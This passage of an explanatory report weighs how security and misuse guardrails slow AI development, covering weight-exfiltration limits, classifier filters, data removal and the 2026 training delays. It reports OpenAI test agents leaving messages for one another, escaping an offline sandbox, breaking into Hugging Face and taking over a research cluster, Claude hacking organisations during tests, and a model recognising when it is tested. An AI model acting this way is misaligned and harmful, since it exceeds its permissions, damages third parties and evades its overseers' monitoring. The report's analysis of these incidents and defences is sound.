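to leave, even if the thief used the entire allowance every day. If the company builds the limit into hardware, for example with a cable that can't carry more, it holds even when the attacker controls every computer inside. The security team then has more than six months to notice.

A thief may need less than the full 2 terabytes. Models often still work well when each weight is stored less precisely, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the stored weights. In the example, that is 200 gigabytes, which a thief could copy out in 20 days. The table applies the 10-gigabyte limit and two example limits from RAND to the same model.

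| Limit on outgoing data | Amount per year | Time to take all 2,000 GB | Time to take 200 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB a day | 3,650 GB | 200 days | 20 days |
| 5% of the weights a year (level four, all connections) | 100 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the weights a year (level three, for people running their own code) | 20 GB | 100 years | 10 years |

RAND's level four example is more than 36 times stricter than a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, though RAND says setting the right threshold needs more research. The approach would fail if much smaller models became dangerous.

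In heated arguments about these limits, some of the RAND experts called them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both groups can be right about the burden, because it depends on the work. Ten gigabytes holds more than a billion words of English, so a researcher who only reads a model's answers would never notice the limit. A researcher who records the activity inside the model could reach it quickly, and one full copy of the weights would use up 200 days' allowance. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only summaries, or removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answers.

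A public product is much harder to fit under a strict data limit. At about six bytes a word, 100 gigabytes a year is roughly 17 billion words, or about 170 words a year for each of 100 million customers. A company could run multiple secure sites, each with its own limit, but it would need a great many of them.

Anthropic has started with a looser version, using preliminary controls that monitor for unusual data flows and block suspicious ones. It hopes to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very hard to take the weights before being caught. It also found that imposing any limit forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which made attacks easier to detect.

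### Encryption inside the chip

Companies can encrypt weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Anyone who controls the computer around the chip may be able to read them at that point. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that. The weights reach the chip in encrypted form, and the chip keeps the key in a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. The chip decrypts the weights only for code that the company has audited and signed, and that code can return the model's answers but never the weights or the key. A dishonest administrator at a cloud provider could then run the machine but couldn't copy the model.

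RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although in 2024 it was not ready for routine use on AI chips. According to Thiergart and colleagues, there were still gaps in March 2026. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relied on a separate processor for some of the protection, and commercial products were not designed to resist physical attacks on the chip. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's AI chips did not yet support the technique. elsiejang1 also points out that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip that runs them, and Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA.

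Researchers have the daily burden of getting approval for any code that touches the weights. For the company, the greater burden may be a narrower choice of chips, since a developer short of computing power can't easily refuse the ones with weaker protection. Security features also take years to design, and the task force says AI companies must press for them while the manufacturer is still planning the chip. None of these three sources gives a figure for how much confidential computing would slow training.

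### Vetted software, data and staff

An attacker who can't break into a company directly may try to get in through software the company installs. The usual defence is to allow only programs on an approved list. Anthropic's 2025 controls include such a list for company devices. RAND's level four requires a thorough security review before a program is added to the list, and RAND thought popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail because they depend on so much other software. A company would need a very large effort to secure those platforms or write its own. Until it finished, its researchers would lose tools they use every day, and afterwards they would still have to wait for a review before trying a new one.

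Training data can carry attacks as well. Under the level five draft, all outside data would stay in a separate area while automated systems screened it, and people would review what those systems flagged. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening does not work against sophisticated attackers. For now, this control would add delay but little assurance against the states that level five is meant to stop.

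Vetting is meant to catch people who might steal a model or give in to pressure. At level three, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. The task force proposes five tiers of trust. People in the highest tier would be interviewed, have their references questioned, accept intensive monitoring of their work on the most sensitive systems, and face restrictions after leaving the company. These measures slow hiring and may put off good researchers, though neither document estimates by how much.

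Private vetting might still miss a well-prepared spy. The task force is unsure whether companies can vet people adequately without the government's legal powers and intelligence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes legally requiring companies to protect their weights and to work with the government against major attackers.

### Buildings and machines

All of these controls depend on keeping attackers from getting physical access to the hardware. Attackers might steal equipment, attach a device to a server, or tamper with a chip before delivery. Export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips, but they don't protect a data centre that already has them.

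At level three, every route to the machines passes at least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints. Guards search for intruders frequently, perhaps every hour, and for unauthorised devices about once a month. The level five draft would move sensitive work into sealed rooms, normally without windows, with shielding to keep electronic signals from leaking out. People would enter through pairs of interlocking doors designed to stop anyone from slipping in behind them. Staff would inspect important components, for example with X-rays and electrical tests. Chips would detect tampering and might erase their secrets in response.

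These rooms would also be inconvenient for research. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls. Only people in the highest tier of trust could enter without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. A researcher from a lower tier working there would take up the time of someone in the top tier for the whole visit.

### What the published figures cover

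Nevo estimates that full-scale level five facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes a government-led effort over two to three years, starting with small pilot sites that could run models but not pretrain them. RAND says that a company at level three should have a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of its workforce, whichever is larger, so a company of 1,000 would need 50. At level four, the team should have about 100 people or more.

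Money and hiring affect speed only indirectly, and these are planning figures, not records of spending. RAND, the task force and Anthropic's 2025 announcement all leave out how much research time the controls take, which matters most here. The best evidence that security work can hold up development came later, when Anthropic delayed training in November 2026 partly to better protect its model weights.

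Nevo argues that preparing for level five does not in itself slow AI progress, because the country would develop the tools first and decide later whether to use them. This is true of most of the preparation, as long as it doesn't take engineers or money away from research. But Nevo also accepts that speed and security conflict to some extent. That conflict would begin when a company switched the protections on.

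### Why locked weights do not stop distillation

Controls on weights don't prevent distillation, because a competitor can train its own model using only the answers the company sells. The competitor then benefits from expensive research for much less than the research cost.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy genuine customer could easily exceed. A limit on outgoing data wouldn't have helped either. At 4 kilobytes each, 16 million answers would total 64 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the weights in the earlier example.

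Companies therefore have to look for patterns across many accounts. RAND recommended this in 2024, along with limiting how fast each account can use the model, blocking suspicious requests and suspending the accounts behind them. For level four, it also recommended making small random changes to the model's output, which should make the answers less useful for copying. After the campaigns, Anthropic said it had built systems to recognise distillation and tightened identity checks on the kinds of account the campaigns had exploited most often, such as those for education and start-ups.

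These measures mostly inconvenience customers. A start-up may wait longer for an account, and an outside researcher who sends thousands of test questions may be mistaken for someone trying to copy the model. The company's own researchers can keep working on the next model as before, except those who help build the detection systems. A company could rule out distillation by outsiders by keeping its best model to itself. That would also make level five easier to reach, but the company would have to pay for the model without selling access to it.

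## Do guardrails against misuse slow development, or only release?

Guardrails mostly delay release. A company can finish a model, decide that it is too good at hacking to sell safely, and keep using it for research while engineers improve the filters. The Observer column that favoured research at full speed relied on this distinction between developing and deploying a technology. But guardrails can also slow development, because a delayed release holds back revenue that would help fund the next model, engineers working on filters have less time for that model, and some guardrails change the training itself.

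### Training a model to refuse

In the later stages of training, a developer can give a model harmful requests and reward it for declining them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an announcement of a new filter, mentions that the company trains its Claude models to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. Refusing takes almost no extra computation, because the same model that would have answered writes the refusal. The usual drawback is needless refusals. For example, a model trained to avoid dangerous chemistry may refuse to help a student with ordinary homework. Developers seem to be getting better at avoiding this. After reading Anthropic's report on its Mythos model, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *Claude Mythos* that the model was very good at refusing harmful requests without adding many unnecessary refusals.

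People can get around refusal training with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its training, for instance by hiding a forbidden question in a riddle or in scattered pieces of computer code. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of jailbreaks worked in a test on a model that had refusal training but no filters. Plain harmful requests would succeed much less often, but a company can't count on people who want to cause harm to ask plainly.

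### Filters on requests and answers

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model called a classifier, that reads the messages between the user and the main model and blocks anything dangerous. Anthropic trains its classifier on example conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with.

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers, in 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations.

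The current system is far cheaper because it saves the expensive check for suspicious conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how it works. As the main model reads and writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers. A simple formula called a probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives a score for how harmful the conversation looks. This costs almost nothing, since the model has already calculated the numbers. If the score is high enough, a classifier reads both sides of the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

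final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In a month of real traffic, the probe passed only about 5.5% of it to the classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier designs. They counted a serious weakness whenever an attack got detailed harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Extra computation, with the older filters as 100 | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Real requests refused |
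|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters, which check requests and answers separately | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear, since Anthropic reports that the current system adds roughly 1%. The improvement in refusals is harder to judge. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first figure comes from the small 2025 sample and the second from a month in which the new filter ran in the background without blocking anyone. In the table, which compares the designs on real traffic, refusals fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%, and two of the intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the current one. Still, the current rate of one request in 2,000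 is very low.

That average hides large differences between users. These filters screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so most people will never notice them, while a virologist might run into them often. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei has said that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use that strictness in their own sales pitches. The safeguards therefore also lose Anthropic some customers.

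The current filter held up well. Testers made roughly 198,000 attempts to get past it over about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, but no universal jailbreak, which is a single method that works on all the test questions. Experts outside the main test programme found universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so someone may eventually do the same to its successor. Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. On a test of PhD-level science, Claude's score fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another.

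Filters slow development directly only if they take chips from research. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, with 60,000 serving customers and 40,000 doing research, and can't get any more. If it keeps all its customers and filters everything they send, a filter that adds 23.7% to the work of serving them would take about 14,200 of the research chips, or over a third. A filter that adds 1% would take 600, or 1.5%. A company short of chips therefore had to weigh this type of filter against research in 2025, but hardly has to now.

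### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can also keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject by removing the material from its training data. This has to be done before training, so it could delay the next model in a way that a filter added later would not.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data need not take long. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes removing biology that might help someone make a weapon. A keyword search cleared more than 90% of the documents, and a small classifier examined the rest. Both steps together took about a day and a half on 80 chips and used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In its strictest form, the method removed about 8% of the documents in the main collection, yet the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Their models were small, with 6.9 billion weights,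 and a frontier developer has much more text to check. But it could do much of the checking while it prepared the rest of the training run.

Hacking skills are harder to remove from a model than knowledge of biology because they overlap so much with ordinary programming. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to remove them from Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found that hacking material had got into both the text and the practice tasks it used in later training. It removed this material but kept the general programming tasks.

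Moonshot then tested how well the model could find and exploit flaws in software. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the removal. K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The score rose by 48 points instead of 57.5, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

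This may be partly because Moonshot built the new model on the same base as the old one and mainly changed the later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Leaving material out of that training doesn't erase what the base model has already learned. A model that becomes much better at programming will probably also become better at finding mistakes in programs, whatever the developer leaves out.

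The 9.5-point loss also affects defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. That work requires a model that is good at finding flaws.

Removing data doesn't have to deprive the developer's own researchers of the ability, however. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could train the missing material back into a model fairly efficiently, without starting again, but that this would be expensive for an outsider. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that other methods produce two versions from the start, so that trusted users can have the full one.

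### Vetted access and the case of Mythos

The last kind of guardrail is to vet customers and give the riskiest abilities only to those who pass. This costs the company sales and makes everyone else wait. The best-known case is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Simon Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) explains that Anthropic thought the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing to give a small group of partners access so they could fix their software first. The partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview*.

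Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on 24 February, according to a company report cited in *joanv's shortform* on LessWrong. joanv infers, with some surprise, that Anthropic checked the model's alignment within about 24 hours before allowing this. If so, its researchers waited about a day for the model, while most customers waited 15 weeks, until Anthropic released a version to the public on 9 June.

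A company doesn't have to hold a whole model back if it can give different users different safeguards. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, and offered vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By September the company was describing the two as the same model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable refuses the riskiest requests or passes them to another Claude model. OpenAI similarly offered GPT-5.5 to the public and GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders.

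Amodei said in October that by waiting, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This could mean that rivals caught up in research, or only in what they sold. The second reading fits better with his November essay, which links to the same statement and mentions giving up revenue or parts of the company's "commercial lead". By June, customers could buy GPT-5.5, which matched the first version of Mythos on a range of hacking tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Anthropic therefore lost a selling point, but that doesn't show how far ahead its unreleased models were.

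Safety may not explain all of the delay. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that a shortage of computing capacity probably influenced the decision too, since AI companies were already rationing their chips. If so, Anthropic would have had to limit access for a while anyway, and the safeguards were less of a burden than Amodei's estimate suggests. Sceptics add that GPT-5.5 was released without a cyber catastrophe. This is some evidence that Anthropic was too cautious, but a few weeks is too short a period to learn much about the risk of rare disasters.

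### Anthropic's hold on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. Customers kept access to the models they had, including Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier.

The cheap and accurate filters described above are for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company may still have to wait for better filters against hacking. Hacking is probably harder to filter, because an engineer repairing a flaw and a criminal exploiting it may ask the same question. Someone also has to notice when a customer spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests.

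Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The post is mainly about the company's delay to training, which outsiders can't observe. They can see whether a new model has gone on sale, but not whether one was ready earlier, so they can't easily tell how long a release has been held back.

### What a late release costs research

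A company that can't sell its newest model loses revenue, some of which would have paid for chips and researchers. Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its share sale that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, as Tech Trenches reports. Such filings tend to list even remote risks, and this warning covers more than late releases. Because companies order chips long in advance, a few weeks of lost sales probably wouldn't change how many a company has that month, but a year of lost sales might well reduce how many it can order next.

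Holding back a model for a short time may even speed up development. A model with few users needs few chips, and the company can give the spare ones to its researchers if it has no better use for them. This would matter most at a company as short of computing capacity as R&D World believes Anthropic was in April.

Customers also help improve a model by using it in ways its makers didn't think of. A few dozen partners will find fewer of its faults than millions of users would. Limiting release may also make the filters less effective, since Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve them. They tested their system on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already on sale, so a company can do this kind of work without releasing its newest model. But people may ask a stronger model for different things, and some problems will appear only after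 release.

Building guardrails also takes skilled people. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues has 29 authors, all at Anthropic. It doesn't report how much time they spent, and some only supervised or advised, but engineers who can build a probe inside a frontier model could do other valuable research.

The company can still use the unreleased model itself. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so a better Claude helps build the next one whether or not it is released. If an unreleased model made researchers only 10% faster, 15 weeks of using it would give them an extra week and a half of work, while rivals' researchers couldn't use it at all.

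A hold on release that lasts a few months, then, probably slows development only slightly, though a longer one would slow it more. The same is probably true of rules that apply only to release, such as the US government's 30-day review. Anthropic seems to recognise this, because it announced a separate 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. However, the hold on release may also affect internal use. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models inside the company as well as to customers. A check that keeps a model from the company's own researchers slows development, even if its only purpose is to prevent harm.

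### Why guardrails need secure weights

Most guardrails work only while the company controls the model. The table shows what happens to each kind if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them.

| Guardrail | What happens once others have the weights |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | It stays in the model, but further training can usually undo it within a few hundred steps |
| Filters | They stay on the company's computers |
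| Data removal | The gap in knowledge stays, and is much harder to fill |
| Vetted access | It ends, since nobody needs an account |

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the biology they had left out for 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, and the models still failed to learn much of it. This makes data removal the most useful of the four guardrails for open-weight models. The alternatives can be weak. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with hacking.

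Removing data has limits too. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the missing text.

Filters may help against distillation, where locked weights don't. A developer that distils a rival's model will get few examples of anything the rival's filters block, so it may copy the model's programming skill without much of its hacking skill. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind American models at hacking.

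For a model like Mythos, however, the guardrails depend heavily on security. If someone had stolen the weights in March, before most of the partners had started, the defenders would have lost their head start. Withholding a model also gives people more reason to steal it, because they can't buy access.

Even perfect security would have protected the head start only until another developer built a similar model. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other developers would have such models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. By October it was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

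## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some training in 2026, and both gave security as one of the reasons. OpenAI slowed down in the summer, after its own agents had attacked another company and a new model had proved unusually good at hacking. Anthropic postponed a training run in the autumn and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Both companies used "security" to refer to several kinds of work, only some of which was meant to prevent theft.

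### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find a hidden answer by exploiting a software flaw. The set included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on those tasks caused much of the trouble.

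The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. They found a way to leave each other messages in shared software, got onto the internet through it, and looked for solutions on other companies' computers. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data, and copied some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Fortune (2026) adds that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Some agents refused to join in, and a few objected on ethical grounds.

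OpenAI's security monitoring flagged the agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in. An internal team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the reasoning of many of its agents and flag dangerous behaviour, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Running the models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could also reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI had protected its products better than its research, and much of the delay that followed came from closing that gap.

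### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way to run code. It then reviewed its computing jobs one by one to decide which could safely restart.

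OpenAI announced a second problem on 7 August. It could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's safety policy. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) explains that a model at this level can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws without human help. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. Sam Altman said the company needed "a little longer" to release the model safely.

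On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its engineers used the time to strengthen the research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, partly to gather evidence that the models would behave well in the large one.

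| Work | When OpenAI stopped it | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | Immediately after the incident | One by one, with some still waiting on 26 August |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models planned for release | By 4 August at the latest | After two weeks, by 18 August |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August at the latest | Still on hold on 26 August |
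| Work on Astra without the stricter protections | 7 August | Gradually, starting with safety and alignment work |
| Release of Astra | Slowed on 7 August | Released by 7 September |

The date in the second row is inferred from the length of the pause, since a two-week pause that was over by 18 August must have begun by 4 August. TechSpot complained that OpenAI never said when the slowdown started or when the company would return to its normal pace. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, told TIME in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. Rodriguez later described the pause in the biggest run as lasting "a few weeks", which suggests it has ended, but gave no restart date.

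Astra was delayed only briefly. The Rundown AI was discussing its launch page by 7 September, so OpenAI released it within about a month of the 7 August announcement. On a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported unauthorised activity in 0% of cases with Astra, compared with about 48% for its earlier model Sol without the usual product safeguards. But Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so the 0% may understate how often Astra would take unauthorised actions outside tests.

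OpenAI's delays continued after the summer's work. On 28 September, the company halted the rollout of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### Anthropic moves its next training run to January

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave some pretraining researchers security tasks. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. The incidents were not the only reason for the transfers, since Fortune (2026) dates the first transfers to April.

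In mid-August, Anthropic was still arguing that its most capable models didn't require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The autumn delay was for the next generation of models, for which Anthropic had set a higher standard.

Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the time was mainly for improving the security of the model's weights and its alignment. He said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's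 president, wrote a few hours later that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

Most of Anthropic's delay may still have been ahead when Amodei announced it. If the delay lasts exactly six weeks and ends in January, training was originally due to start on 20 November at the earliest, so no more than ten days of the delay had passed by the time of his announcement.

Anthropic did several things to make its weights harder to steal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also replacing outside software with its own, one of the most laborious measures RAND recommended.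 Claude is helping to write the replacements, which may make the work much faster than RAND expected in 2024.

Other work was on alignment. Anthropic is improving the data it uses in pretraining and the tasks it uses in reinforcement learning. Before adopting a major new training method, it now checks whether the method is safe and whether people could still monitor the resulting model.

All this takes people away from building more capable models. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that handle reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. Amodei also disclosed a separate internal delay, in which Anthropic limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces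 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

### A business risk in October, a safety measure in November

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors. Tech Trenches found it listed among the business risks in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Anthropic wrote there that it had recently decided to postpone pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to strengthen its protection against weight theft. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei's essay appeared 11 days later.

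Tech Trenches attributes the change in tone to marketing, because Anthropic described the same delay to investors as a danger and to everyone else as a sign of responsibility. But both descriptions can be true, since a delay can lose a company sales and also make its next model safer.

More importantly, the stated reasons differ. The prospectus passage that Tech Trenches cites gives only theft as the reason, while the essay gives both theft and alignment. Anthropic may have added the alignment work later, or its lawyers may have left it out of the prospectus because theft was easier to explain to investors. Either way, the prospectus is the better evidence that security can delay training. It attributed a delay of more than a month to protection against theft, and a company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus.

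It also shows that Anthropic knew before the original November date that its protections wouldn't be ready. The unfinished security work delayed training because the company chose to wait rather than train the model with weaker protection.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches points out that the stock joined a set of widely followed indexes that day, so index funds had to buy it whatever he wrote. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors thought the delay was harmless.

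### How much progress did Anthropic lose?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. Amodei put Chinese developers no more than 6 to 12 months behind in most cases, so six weeks would be 12% to 23% of that gap.

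Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project reached a very different figure, estimating that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. They assumed that Anthropic's other research would continue, and they think their estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei's figure was about when Anthropic's next model would be ready compared with its rivals' models, while the AI Futures Project's was an estimate of when AI would become dangerously capable. That might happen only several models later, and a six-week delay to one model doesn't necessarily delay all the later ones by six weeks.

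One reason is that Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. When pretraining starts in January, they can use six more weeks of discoveries, so the model will be late but probably better than the one they would have started in November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei's comment that continuing smaller-scale research would recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time. The company can also use the chips it had reserved for pretraining to run experiments or give existing models more reinforcement learning.

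Researchers at a company that delays training can also still use its current AI models. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) studied a different measure, a rule that makes companies wait before using a new model for research. Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, they found that such waits slow progress relatively little because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

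What Anthropic mainly loses, then, is the extra help its researchers would have had from the new model during those six weeks. A simple calculation shows how small that could be. It is only an illustration, and the AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed. Suppose the new model would make research faster by a fraction g. Without it, researchers fall behind by 42 × g days of work at their old speed. Once they have the model, they catch up at the new speed, so the delay to everything that follows is

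42 × g ÷ (1 + g) days.

| How much the new model would speed up research | Delay to later progress |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2 days |
| 10% | 4 days |
| 25% | 8 days |
| 50% | 14 days |
| 100% | 21 days |

The AI Futures Project's figure of two to three days would imply that the next model speeds up research by about 5% to 8% compared with the models Anthropic already has. The speed-up could easily be larger. METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that a few generations of models have made a big difference. If the next one made research 50% faster, the delay would be two weeks.

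The AI Futures Project's calculation also leaves out the staff transfers, since it covers only the pretraining delay. Moving more than 100 people, some of them senior, could slow research by more than a few days if they stayed away for a year. Lifland and his colleagues want a full pause in AI research, so they have some reason to stress how little a milder measure achieves. But they expect Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research to have a much larger effect if the company keeps it up.

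If the estimate is roughly right, the delay gives society almost no extra time to prepare for dangerous AI. It is much more worthwhile as a security measure, because Anthropic gets six more weeks to protect a model that people will want to steal and loses only a few days of long-run progress. The company may still lose a lot of sales if a rival is selling a better model during those weeks.

### How much did OpenAI lose?

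The effect on OpenAI is harder to estimate because the company described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't say how many weeks it had lost overall. Its measures probably disrupted research more directly than Anthropic's pretraining delay, because OpenAI restricted the experiments themselves. It also lost some help from its best model. ThePrint reports that OpenAI considered Astra capable of doing the work of an entry-level AI researcher, so pausing work with Astra may have been somewhat like working without junior staff.

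The monitoring will continue after the pauses end. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the computation that the monitored models use to read and write. If the company has only 10,000 chips for the models and their monitors, the monitors use about 1,700, so the models do a sixth less work. Over a year, that equals two months of lost work, compared with two weeks for the pause in reinforcement learning.

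This overstates the effect on the company as a whole. The 20% doesn't include the computation that reinforcement learning uses to adjust the weights, and OpenAI can buy more chips. The overhead may also fall, as it did for Anthropic's misuse filters, though probably by less, because OpenAI already runs its more compute-intensive monitors only on activity flagged by detectors that use little compute.

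### Can outsiders verify a delay?

To confirm that a company has postponed a training run, an outsider needs to know when the company planned to start and when it actually started. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic is the only source for both dates. No outsider saw the plan for November or will see the run begin in January.

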